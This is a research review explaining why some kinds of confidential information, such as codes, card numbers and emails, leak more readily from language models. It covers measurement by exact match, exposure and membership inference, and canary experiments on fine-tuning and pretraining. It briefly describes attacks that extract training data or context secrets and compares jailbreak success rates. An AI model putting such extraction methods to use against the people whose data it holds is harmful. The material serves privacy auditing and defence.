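# Why some kinds of confidential information leak more easily from language models than others

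## What a leak is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. People use these models as chatbots, as writing and coding assistants, and increasingly as agents that read a person's mail or a company's files and act on them. In these roles, models handle a lot of confidential information, such as card numbers, passwords, diagnoses, a developer's hidden instructions or the terms of an unsigned deal. In this report, a secret is a piece of information that someone wants the model not to give to the person asking. A leak is any output from which an outsider can learn all or part of a secret. Some kinds of secret leak far more readily than others, and understanding why requires a rough idea of how a model produces text.

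A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a model of English gives "lamb" a high probability after "Mary had a little". It gives "the" a low one, even though "the" is a common word, because the phrase needs a noun. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. It can always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same question may get different answers. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. A model therefore gives every possible card number some probability, however tiny, so whether it has memorized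 a particular number is usually a matter of degree.

### Two places a secret can sit

The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, set during training, when an algorithm goes through a huge body of text and adjusts them to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. If training stores a phone number from a web page in the weights, that number is a memorized secret. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including the conversation, any documents the software has fetched, and the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions and is usually hidden from the user. A phone number that the user typed into the conversation is an in-context secret.

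Memorized secrets and in-context secrets leak for different reasons. A model can leak a memorized secret only if training stored it, and training does not store most of its data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. A model can read a secret in its context and could copy it out token by token, so whether the secret leaks depends on whether the model withholds it. Withholding can fail in ways that are hard to see. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial models that refused all 160 direct requests for a number in their context, yet the number could be partly recovered from their answers to unrelated questions. The two kinds of leak also need different remedies, since removing duplicate pages from the training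 data reduces memorization but does not protect a password pasted into a prompt.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, draw much the same line between the model as a data store and the model as an agent handling other people's information, and argue that researchers have worried too much about the data store. In their view, text that appeared fewer than four times in a model's main training run poses no significant risk of word-for-word leakage. They make an exception for fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a smaller, more specialized dataset and passes over the same few records many times. Their argument concerns typical risk, and leakage that is negligible across a whole corpus can still include somebody's phone number. Of the 1,322 privacy papers they reviewed from 2016 to 2025, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and 2.0% with agents leaking their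 context. Because of this imbalance, the evidence on memorized secrets is older and deeper than the evidence on secrets in context.

### Structure, salience, plausibility, and the trouble with repetition

Three properties of a secret might plausibly predict how easily it leaks.

A secret's structure is its length, character set and any recognizable format. A payment card number is recognizable without a label because it has sixteen digits in groups of four, but a wifi password that a café owner made up is not.

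Salience is how strongly the secret stands out to the model because of its label, its position or the emphasis of the instruction protecting it. Similarly, a letter in an office stands out more in a red envelope marked "confidential" on top of the pile than it would unmarked in the middle.

Plausibility is how likely a secret's text would be under the model if the model had never been trained on it. Carlini and colleagues point out that a decent model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. Its logarithmic form is −log2 of the passage's probability, measured in bits. Entropy, also measured in bits, describes how unpredictable the source of a string is. A four-digit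 code drawn at random has 13.29 bits of entropy, regardless of the probability a model assigns to it.

To judge these properties in memorized secrets, researchers have to hold repetition fixed. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the effect of repetition in training as the most widely corroborated result in the memorization literature. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured it directly. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, some once and others up to 50 times, and then prompted each model with the text that had preceded each value. Two of the models produced at least half of the values that had appeared 10 times. A third reached that level only at 50 copies. The fourth, VaultGemma-1B, never reached it; its developers had pretrained it with differential privacy, a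 technique that limits how much any one training sequence can influence the result. So if a model leaks phone numbers more than passwords, the reason may simply be that phone numbers are repeated more often in its training data, for example in email signatures.

Studies also need to compare passages at several levels of repetition, because the effect of complexity on memorization changes with the number of copies. In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Arnold (2025) compared simple passages (boilerplate from a privacy policy, for example) with complex ones of equal length from the training data of the GPT-Neo models, grouped by number of copies. Below 10 copies, models of every size memorized the complex passages less. Between 10 and 100 copies, the large models still memorized them less, but the difference was smaller, while the small models memorized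 them more. Above 100 copies, complexity made little difference. A study that pooled all these passages could have found almost any effect of complexity, depending on its mix of repetition levels. Invented secrets placed in a prompt avoid this problem because no model has trained on them.

### From exact match to exposure

The simplest measure of a leak is exact match, meaning that the secret appears in the output character for character. For memorized text, testers commonly split a training passage in two, give the model the first part, and check whether greedy decoding produces the rest.

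Exact match can count a plausible string as memorized even when the model never memorized it. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model may well continue with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name. They divide the probability of the continuation after its own opening by its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. A large ratio means that this particular opening makes the continuation much more likely. Of the sequences that the older test would have labelled as memorized by the largest OPT and Llama models, between 55% and 90% failed the new one. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly shows that strings listed in earlier work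 as memorized by one model could be reproduced by another trained on different data.

A cleaner, counterfactual test measures how much better a model predicts a passage when trained with it than when trained without it. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, adopt this difference as the formal definition of memorization, but measuring it requires retraining, so researchers rarely do it at scale. Long random codes mostly avoid the problem of a model predicting text it hasn't memorized, since skill at English doesn't help it guess nine random digits.

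Partial match gives credit for recovering less than the whole secret. For a code, the score can be the share of digits the tester recovers. Blind guessing gets 10% of digits right but only one four-digit code in 10,000. An attacker who gets each digit right 40% of the time, independently, is far above chance but still recovers the full code in fewer than 3% of cases. For a fact stated in words, a second model usually judges whether the answer gave the fact away, and judges don't make the same kinds of mistakes on every system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two systems both fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports failure rates of 60% and 46% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

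Both kinds of match can be scored on one output or on many. If a secret comes out with probability p on a single try, then the probability that it comes out at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show how much a single greedy try can miss. In one of their examples, the correct next token was at one point only the second most likely. Greedy decoding chose the most likely token and never returned to the correct passage, but random sampling produced the entire passage 16.2% of the time. They then tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from the Enron archive. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them, while sampling with a very large number of tries extracted up to 9.04%. The choice of measure also changed how models ranked. Pythia 1B appeared to leak more than GPT-Neo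 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling, at every number of tries. To check whether enough tries would produce any email by accident, the researchers ran the same test on emails the model had never seen. At the most permissive setting, they extracted under 1% of those, compared with more than 5% of the training emails.

Membership inference tests whether a text the tester already has was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar texts that were not. This can succeed where extraction fails, since training may raise a text's probability slightly without making the model likely to write it out. Noor and colleagues compared membership scores, exposure scores and extraction results for the same planted values and found that strong scores did not reliably identify the values that later emerged. Membership inference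 does not apply to a secret that appears only in the context.

Exposure lies somewhere between these measures. Carlini and colleagues devised it for canaries, invented secrets that a tester plants in training data in order to measure their leakage later. The tester lists every value the secret could have had, sorts the list by the probability the model gives each value, and finds the true one's place:

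exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank)

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, and log2(10,000) is 13.29.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure in bits | What it means for someone guessing in the model's order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | Right on the first guess |
| 100 | 6.64 | Right on the hundredth guess |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | About what a model that never saw the code would give |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | Right on the last guess |

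Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed to find the secret. The score detects memorization long before the code appears in any output, but top rank among the candidates does not guarantee that the model will ever write the code, since some other kind of text may be more likely at that point. Scores are also not comparable across secrets of different sizes. A score of 13.29 bits is the maximum for a four-digit code, but for a nine-digit number, where the maximum is 29.90, it puts the true value in 100,000th place. Measuring exposure also requires a list of alternatives, or at least a way to sample them, which is easy for a code but difficult for a fact such as why a company dropped a supplier.

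### Why published rates do not line up

If a secret leaks in 5% of independent attempts, the probability that it leaks at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model on the same secret and correctly report 5% and 64%, if one reports the rate per attempt and the other the rate over 20 attempts.

Published work has had this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its method of getting around a model's refusals, against 31% for a rival method. The new method used 392 tries per request, while the rival used one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

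The formula holds for a single secret with a single p, so it cannot reliably convert one kind of figure into the other when the figures are averages over many secrets. Suppose that 5% of all attempts in a test succeed. If every secret leaks 5% of the time, 64% of the secrets will have leaked after 20 attempts each. If one secret in twenty leaks every time and the others never do, only 5% will have leaked. We can't distinguish these cases by the average alone, and the difference between them is most of what we need to know to determine which kinds of secret leak.

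A leak rate depends on what is counted. Suppose a test covers four models, with 50 secrets each and 20 attempts per secret, for a total of 4,000 attempts. The testers see 60 leaks, which come from 12 of the 200 model-secret pairs and involve three of the four models.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 60 of 4,000 | 1.5% |
| Per secret | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Per model | 3 of 4 | 75% |

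*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models by giving them a file of personal facts about an invented user and having them write messages on the user's behalf. A fact counted as leaked if it appeared in even one message where it did not belong. The leak rate for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5, was 0.1% after one writing task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each of the 40 tasks five times.

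Leak rates also depend on what the tester knows at the start. Noor and colleagues assume the attacker knows the words just before the secret, while Fairoze and colleagues assume the attacker knows how many digits it has. For all these reasons, the most useful comparisons are within a single study, where different kinds of secret are tested with the same model, number of attempts and judge. Across studies, the direction of an effect can be compared with some confidence, but usually not its size.

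## Random codes planted in training data

Carlini and colleagues planted their codes in a small collection of financial news, about 5 megabytes of text. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017", trained a network of about 600,000 parameters to predict the next character, and then used it to score all one billion nine-digit numbers in the same sentence. The planted number ranked first, and the runner-up differed from it by a single digit. Most of the other high-ranking numbers were also near copies. Greedy decoding would still have missed the number, because the most likely digit after "is" was 0. In a similar test with a social security number, the network completed the number when given the first two to four digits.

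A single copy of a planted sentence could be enough for the network to memorize the code, since training went over the same text many times. The researchers tracked exposure during training. This score, measured in bits, rises as the true code moves up the model's ranking. It jumped whenever the network trained on the planted sentence and tended to fall in between. After one pass through the data it was 3 bits, and after three passes it was 8. In a longer run, exposure peaked at the pass where the network best predicted unseen text. Memorization was therefore part of ordinary learning, and stopping before the network overfitted did not prevent it.

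In a smaller experiment on the effect of structure, they planted nine random digits either as an unbroken string or with dashes between the digits, and averaged the results over ten networks. After five passes, the two formats had almost the same exposure, 5.0 bits for the plain string and 5.2 for the dashed one. After ten passes, the plain string had 6.1 bits and the dashed one 11.1. Dashes give no hint of what the digits are, so here a regular format alone made a code easier to recover. However, this result comes from one kind of tiny network, and they also report that in practice the choice of format made little difference.

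Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets. The published emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, contain card numbers and social security numbers that employees sent to each other. The researchers trained a separate network on each of these employees' emails. They recovered two of the four card numbers and one of the six social security numbers they tried to extract.

The Enron test confirmed that models memorize real secrets as well as planted ones, but it doesn't show whether card numbers leak more easily than social security numbers. The estimated exposures ran from 29 to 52 bits for the card numbers and from 10 to 32 for the social security numbers. But a sixteen-digit card number has far more possible values, so it needs a higher exposure to be as easy to guess. A card number at 36 bits and a social security number at 13 bits both leave an attacker with more than 100,000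 guesses to make. The numbers also came from different people's mail and different networks.

### The same code, visible or hidden

In all of Carlini and colleagues' number sentences, the text before the number didn't reveal it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI varied whether the preceding text revealed the number. They fine-tuned models on examples that each consist of an input and a reply. This kind of fine-tuning trains the model to predict only the reply, though it also reads the input.

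The ordinary training examples came from several tasks, including rewriting rough emails politely, sorting customers' banking queries by topic, and, for models that can read images, locating a button or text field in a screenshot. The researchers replaced some of these examples with canaries. In an email canary, the reply ended with a signature that included a four-digit code. In a banking canary, the reply gave the customer's name and a four-digit request reference. In a screenshot canary, the model had to type a longer code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP.

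The reply always contained the code. In the input, the same code could be visible, encoded (written in binary, for example) or redacted.

After training, the researchers hid the code from the input and measured its exposure. The highest possible score was 13.29 bits for the four-digit codes and 14.29 bits for the screenshot codes, which they ranked against 19,999 random alternatives. A model that has learned nothing about the code scores about 1 bit.

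On the banking task, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had a median exposure below 1.2 bits after training on each visible code 64 times. When the code was redacted, median exposure reached the ceiling by 16 appearances. The other tasks gave the same result, including a fourth in which models answered questions about financial tables.

| Model and task | Median exposure, code visible in training | Median exposure, code redacted in training |
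|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, banking queries | 1.18 bits after 64 appearances | 13.29 bits (ceiling) after 16 |
| Qwen3-14B, financial tables | 0.87 bits after 512 appearances | 13.29 bits (ceiling) after 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 1.39 bits after 128 appearances | 14.29 bits (ceiling) after 4 |

The difference in exact recovery was just as large. In the email task, when each code appeared 64 times, every model trained on redacted codes wrote out all 64 codes under greedy decoding, while no model trained on visible codes wrote out any.

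The models in the visible condition had learned to produce the codes only by copying them from the input. When the researchers left a customer's code in the banking input, GPT-OSS-20B reproduced it every time, and when they swapped in a different code for the same customer, it reproduced the new one every time.

### Why a visible code is barely memorized

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the reply more probable. Suppose a model can already copy each digit of a four-digit code from the input with 99% confidence. Its loss (−log2 of the probability) on all four digits is then about 0.06 bits, and learning which code belongs to this customer would barely reduce it. If the code is redacted from the input, the model can at first do no better than guess among 10,000 possibilities, for a loss of 13.29 bits. Only the name, the address and the wording of the message distinguish this example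 from the others, so the model can reduce the loss only by associating the code with them. An attacker who knows the name can later exploit that association.

This account predicts that a disguised code should fall in between, depending on how hard the disguise is for the model to undo. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this with screenshots in which the code's characters were reversed in blocks, shifted along the alphabet, or both. After four appearances, reversal alone left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's median exposure between 1.2 and 1.9 bits. The larger of two shifts raised it to 3.05 bits, and combining that shift with a full reversal raised it to 8.76. When the code was redacted, median exposure was at the 14.29-bit ceiling.

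In many of these cases the model had not learned to undo the disguise. Two Qwen3 models that had trained on email codes written in binary could recover all 64 training codes from their binary forms, but none of 256 new ones. They often got the first digit of a new code right but usually got the last wrong.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence for the explanation in *TRAP*. They fine-tuned small models on invented job applications. For each applicant, the model had to give a number that could be worked out from six details in the application, but the text never stated the rule. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few passes through the data and memorized almost none of the numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, they memorized each number by linking it to the applicant's name and ID. So a model can avoid memorizing a secret that the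 input never shows, as long as it can work the secret out.

The same study suggests that the protection from copying has a limit. In another version of the task, the model had to copy the applicant's email address, phone number and postal address from the application. The researchers then removed the application and checked whether they could distinguish applicants the model had trained on from applicants it hadn't. They found little sign of memorization up to the point where the model did best on unseen applications, but more when training continued beyond it. These models had at most a billion parameters, and Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest a model that hasn't yet learned to copy might memorize even visible codes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also used a more sensitive test, which can detect memorization well before anyone could extract an address.

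A secret can also appear in the training input but not in the output the model is trained to write. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge reports. People's names appeared in the reports but not in the plans. The researchers then gave each model the text just before a name and let it continue. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.2 1B produced the right name once before fine-tuning and once after. When they also supplied the first letter, the count rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but each count included only 15 different names.

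Szep and colleagues conclude that repetition predicts this kind of leakage poorly, because the number of times a name appeared in the data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. I would not put much weight on this figure alone.

The researchers counted a match whenever the model produced any name from the dataset, even in the wrong place. The model already had 9,638 matches before fine-tuning and 11,754 after, so most of the matches are probably common names that any model would produce.

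### Repetition, timing and neighbouring codes

When the input hides the code, exposure rises steeply with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B's median exposure on the banking task was 3.95 bits after 4 appearances and 8.90 after 8, and it reached the ceiling after 16. For Qwen3-14B on financial tables, it rose from 2.46 bits after 16 appearances to the ceiling after 32. A study that tested only one of these counts could report almost no memorization or almost complete memorization, depending on the count.

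The threshold also varies between models. On the screenshot task, two models reached the ceiling after 4 appearances, a third after 8 and the largest, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, only after 16. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained that model with a learning rate 40 times lower, which makes each training step change the weights less, so its higher threshold does not mean that large models memorize less. After 16 appearances, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the right code first in 199 of 216 tests but wrote it out in only 73.

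When a code appears in training affects how well the model memorizes it, even if the number of appearances stays the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on email codes that each appeared eight times. Median exposure at the end of training was 3.26 bits when all eight appearances fell in roughly the first fifth of training, and 6.80 bits when they fell in the last fifth. The likely reason is that later examples partly overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. Exposure similarly drifted down between appearances in Carlini and colleagues' network.

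The learning rate can reverse this effect. It was constant in the email runs, but developers often lower it towards zero during training, commonly along a cosine curve, so the last examples barely change the weights. The results below are from the banking task, with each code appearing eight times.

| Placement of the eight appearances | Constant learning rate | Cosine decay |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 bits | 8.76 bits |
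| Middle fifth | 8.74 bits | 8.16 bits |
| Last fifth | 13.29 bits | 1.32 bits |

The two banking set-ups also started from different learning rates, so the table alone doesn't prove that the decay caused the reversal. The screenshot experiments are stronger evidence, because the researchers used the same peak rate for both schedules and the direction still reversed in all four models and every repetition. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found more generally that a higher learning rate leads to more memorization, even when the models being compared fit their training data equally well.

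A code's exposure can also depend on which other codes are in the training data. In the screenshot task, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept one group of codes fixed, with the same positions and number of appearances, and added others that appeared 8 or 16 times each. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, median exposure rose from 4.11 to 6.99 bits for fixed codes that appeared once, and from 9.97 bits to the ceiling for those that appeared twice. Median exposure also rose in most other comparisons, although for Qwen2.5-VL-32B it fell slightly for codes that appeared once.

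The added codes replaced ordinary examples, so either the extra codes or the missing examples could be responsible. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran another experiment in which they trained Qwen3-4B on the same main and extra codes and changed only whether the extra ones came shortly before or shortly after the main ones. Putting them before raised exposure for 86% of the main codes, with a median gain of 4.77 bits.

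One possible explanation is that the extra codes teach the model the format of a canary, which leaves it more room to learn the digits. In a single run, the researchers replaced the 64 extra codes that appeared eight times each with 512 different ones that appeared once each. Median exposure of the main codes was 1.16 bits, compared with 1.91 bits without extra codes and 7.21 bits with the repeated ones. Many examples of the format were evidently not enough to raise exposure, and the mechanism is still unknown.

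Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a related effect whose cause is easier to trace. They trained models to give an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. When these examples made up 1% of a larger set of ordinary applications, the models memorized the numbers far more strongly than when they trained on the same few examples alone. Training usually stops when performance on unseen data stops improving. On the random numbers alone, this happened after one pass, because there was nothing general to learn. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept performance improving for several more passes, which gave the models more chances to memorize the numbers. A rare secret can therefore be at greater risk in otherwise useful data than in a file of its own.

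### Comparing kinds of secret

The OpenAI experiments show that the same four digits can go from no measurable leakage to full recovery without any change in their structure. A finding that one kind of secret leaks more than another is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers presented both kinds in the same way.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its customer-service chats. Customers type their account numbers, and the agents repeat them back. The agents also send password-reset codes from another system, so the codes first appear in the agents' replies. If the model later leaks reset codes but not account numbers, the experiments suggest this is because it could copy the account numbers during training but had to memorize the reset codes. A tester might instead attribute the difference to length or format. If the agents had looked up the account numbers and the customers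 had typed the reset codes, the model might have leaked the account numbers instead.

Timing and neighbouring codes can mislead in the same way. If a company trains on its records in date order and one kind of secret appears mostly in the newest records, the learning-rate schedule could make that kind look unusually safe or unusually exposed. A fair test would put each kind of secret into the same templates, at the same positions and with the same number of copies, and vary only the secret.

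Schwarzschild and colleagues did not run such a test across kinds of information. Their short numeric codes and longer screenshot codes belonged to different tasks and had different sets of alternatives, and they warn against comparing the absolute scores. Carlini and colleagues came closer by comparing plain and dashed digits, and they found an effect of structure, though in a far smaller network. Structure may well matter, but the effect of presentation is large enough to hide an effect of structure or be mistaken for one.

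### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Schwarzschild and colleagues limit their claims to fine-tuning, and there are good reasons not to apply their numbers to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Pretraining does not usually separate inputs from replies, so the model has to predict nearly every token of a document, including the first mention of any secret. It can copy only later mentions from earlier ones. The low exposure of visible codes therefore does not show that a password that appears once on a web page is safe.

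Ustaomeroglu and colleagues saw this difference when they trained models on every token of a set of student essays containing names, email addresses and phone numbers. The models memorized more and more of these details throughout training. In the task where the model could copy the details from an application, memorization had risen only after performance on unseen data had peaked.

Training on more data can also reduce memorization. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They planted the same texts, such as invented biographies, in both amounts of data, with up to 256 copies of each. For the same number of copies, the models trained on more data memorized less on nearly every test.

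Carlini and colleagues had seen a more extreme case in Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. They planted phrases of random words in its training data, which contained billions of word sequences. Even 10,000 copies of a phrase raised its exposure to only about 10 bits, too little for extraction, whereas one copy of a number had been enough in their 5 megabytes of news. The two models differed in much more than the size of their data, but a threshold such as "16 appearances" means little unless we know how much else the model trained on and how many times it went over the data.

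Repetition still increases the risk in pretraining. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, planted canaries while training a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. For the type of canary the model memorized most easily, going from 1 to 16 copies doubled their measure of privacy risk. Wei and colleagues found that timing also matters. The finished model had not retained texts planted only in the first quarter of pretraining, but it memorized more when the copies were planted only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

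The two stages seem to differ in how neighbouring secrets affect one another. Wei and colleagues trained separate models with only the privacy texts, only the copyright texts or only the test questions, and each behaved like the model that had received all three. Bordt and Pawelczyk likewise found no sign that their ten experiments influenced one another. But these checks involved very different kinds of planted text, which made up less than 2% of the training data. In the OpenAI experiments, by contrast, the added codes had the same format as the codes being tested, and in the banking runs where some canaries appeared more often than others, canaries made up almost a fifth of the training examples. Neither pretraining study tested whether thousands of similar records, such as the entries of a leaked staff directory, make each other easier to extract.

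## Planted texts from ordinary to random

Random codes of the same length are all about equally surprising to a model that has never seen them, so researchers can't use codes alone to test whether plausibility affects leakage. To test this, they plant longer texts that range from ordinary emails to strings of random tokens.

Plausibility could make a planted text either more or less likely to leak. Training raises the probability of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. A token given a 99% chance therefore gets almost no push, while one given a 1% chance gets nearly the maximum, so surprising text should change the weights more. But a model tends to generate text to which it assigns high probability, and text that was extremely improbable before training may still be improbable afterwards.

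Suppose a tester plants two ten-token endings. The first is a routine phrase, and training raises its probability from 2^−15 to 2^−3. The second consists of random tokens, and training raises its probability from 2^−180 to 2^−60. The random ending gained 120 bits and the routine one only 12, so the tester will spot the random ending more easily by comparing the model before and after training. But the model will write the routine ending once in eight tries on average, and the random one about once in a billion billion.

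An attacker can detect that the random ending was in the training data but can't extract it from the model. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that even when a strong membership attack correctly identifies a text as training data, the model is not necessarily more likely to generate it.

Which of these matters more depends on the secret. If an outsider can tell that somebody's record was in a clinic's training data, that alone may reveal a diagnosis. For a phone number, detection helps only someone who already has the number or a short list of candidates.

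### Emails at six temperatures

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how a canary's plausibility affects both detection and extraction. They fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model for one pass on about 466,000 Enron emails. To generate the canaries, they asked the model for realistic internal emails from an American energy company around the year 2000 and sampled its answers at six temperatures between 0.8 and 3.

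Temperature controls how strongly random sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a temperature of 0.8 gives 94%, 5% and 0.3%, and a temperature of 2 gives 70%, 22% and 7%. Gemma's vocabulary has about 260,000 tokens, so at a high temperature the many tokens that don't fit the sentence can add up to a large share of the probability.

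In the published samples, the email at temperature 0.8 is an ordinary note about a delayed propane delivery to Midland. At 1.5 the text is still coherent, with a few odd phrases. At 2 it begins as a normal email, then breaks down into unrelated words. At 3 it is a jumble of different scripts almost from the start.

The researchers compared these emails with five other kinds of text:

| Comparison text | How the researchers made it |
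|---|---|
| Real email | An Enron email they had kept out of the ordinary training data |
| Real beginning, unusual ending | 30 tokens from a real email, followed by 30 fairly surprising tokens from the model |
| Templated personal details | A fixed introduction with an invented name, age, address, degree, job and phone number |
| Repeated rare pair | Two tokens that each occur once in the Enron data but never side by side, repeated 30 times |
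| Random tokens | 60 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary |

For each kind, they made 6,000 texts, planted 3,000 of them and held back the other 3,000 as a control. They ran the experiment with 1, 3, 10 and 30 copies of each planted text. In the attacks, they used only the first 60 tokens of every text so that length could not affect the comparison.

In the membership attack, the tester has the full text and measures how much fine-tuning raised its log probability. A large rise suggests that the text was in the training data. The tester subtracts the original log probability because an ordinary email would otherwise score higher than a strange one even if the model had trained on neither.

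In the reconstruction attack, the tester has only the first 50 tokens and asks the model to produce the next 10 with greedy decoding. The researchers counted exact matches and also near misses with up to five edits.

### Subtracting the lucky guesses

A model can complete many emails it has never seen, because people end emails in much the same way. Mitchell and colleagues therefore count the planted texts the model completes and subtract the number of unseen texts it completes. They call the difference the lift.

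The following invented figures show how much this can matter.

| Kind of text | Planted texts completed | Unseen texts completed | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine sign-offs | 600 of 3,000 | 450 of 3,000 | 150 |
| Odd but readable emails | 240 of 3,000 | 6 of 3,000 | 234 |

The sign-offs leak two and a half times as often as the odd emails by raw count, but the odd emails show more memorization after the subtraction.

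The model completed 20% of the planted sign-offs, but it would have guessed about 15% of them anyway, so only the other 85% could show any effect of training. If training never stopped the model from completing an ending it could already guess, then it memorized (20 − 15) / 85, or about 6%, of the endings it couldn't guess. The same calculation gives about 8% for the odd emails.

The subtraction works only for groups of texts, so it can't identify which 150 of the 600 completed sign-offs the model had memorized. It also needs planted and unseen texts of the same kind, which is easy to arrange with canaries but hard with real secrets. A correct guess can still harm someone, for example when a model works out an email address from a name and an employer, but deleting the person's record from the training data would not prevent that guess.

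### The most detectable texts were not the most extractable

Membership inference worked best on high-temperature text, whether the researchers had planted it once or 30 times. With enough copies, they could separate the planted high-temperature texts from the unseen ones perfectly. Reconstruction worked best at moderate temperatures. Emails sampled at 0.8, 1 and 1.5 had a higher lift than every comparison text in that attack, including the templated personal details. (The researchers left the repeated rare pairs out, since anyone can continue a pair that has already appeared 25 times.)

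The result for personal details is notable because people worry about text with this structure leaking. The published example ends with a ten-digit phone number, so the model has to recover something much like a planted code. Ordinary sentences about pipelines and hedging were easier to recover, even after the researchers subtracted lucky guesses. A model can often narrow down the next word of a sentence from the grammar and topic, so it has less to memorize.

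The membership attack did poorly at detecting random tokens with fewer than 30 copies, so stranger text is not always easier to detect. Text sampled at temperature 3 looks almost as random to a person but was much easier to detect. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the model chose each token based on the ones before it, so the text keeps some of the model's ordinary patterns.

Evidence from pretraining is similar. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced canaries that were much easier to detect than earlier ones, including some built from rare tokens. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the comparison during pretraining, canaries with rare tokens leaked most, followed by model-written text and then random tokens. In the same model, a standard membership attack could not detect ordinary text that appeared only once. A company that tests its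 model only with typical records could therefore miss leaks of unusual ones.

The choice of planted text can decide whether a model passes a privacy test. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with a very weak form of differential privacy and planted each text once. They treated leakage as concerning if an attacker could identify 75% of the planted texts while wrongly flagging 25% of the unseen ones. In one run, only the emails sampled at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 exceeded that level. A tester who had used templated personal details, real emails or random tokens would have concluded the model was safe.

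### How much randomness a model can memorize

Mitchell and colleagues did most of their fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights it adds, and so how much the model can learn. They varied the rank on the one-billion-parameter model, with ten copies of each canary:

| What the researchers trained | Most detectable text |
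|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | Temperatures 0.8 and 1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Temperature 1.5 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | Temperature 2 |
| All weights | Every temperature above 1, and random tokens, at the maximum score |

With very little capacity, the model mainly memorized text that it might have written anyway. As capacity increased, stranger text became the most detectable. Random tokens are therefore not inherently hard to memorize, and a company that trains more of the weights can't assume that random-looking secrets will stay as protected as they appear to be under LoRA.

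Two years earlier, *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (Speicher, Khan and colleagues, 2024) had studied entropy by training models on a single random string up to 100 times. The strings were typically 1,024 tokens long and used 2 to 26 letters of the alphabet. The models, which included Pythia, Phi and Llama 2, had 70 million to 13 billion parameters.

Most of the models went through two phases. They first learned which letters the string contained and guessed among them. In this phase, they scored better on strings with fewer different letters, because guessing is right half the time with two letters and about 4% of the time with 26. Pythia-1B was still doing no better than guessing after about eight passes. The models then began to memorize which letter came at each position, but this time they finished the strings with 13 and 26 different letters first. Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B had not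 fully memorized the strings with two and four letters after 100 passes.

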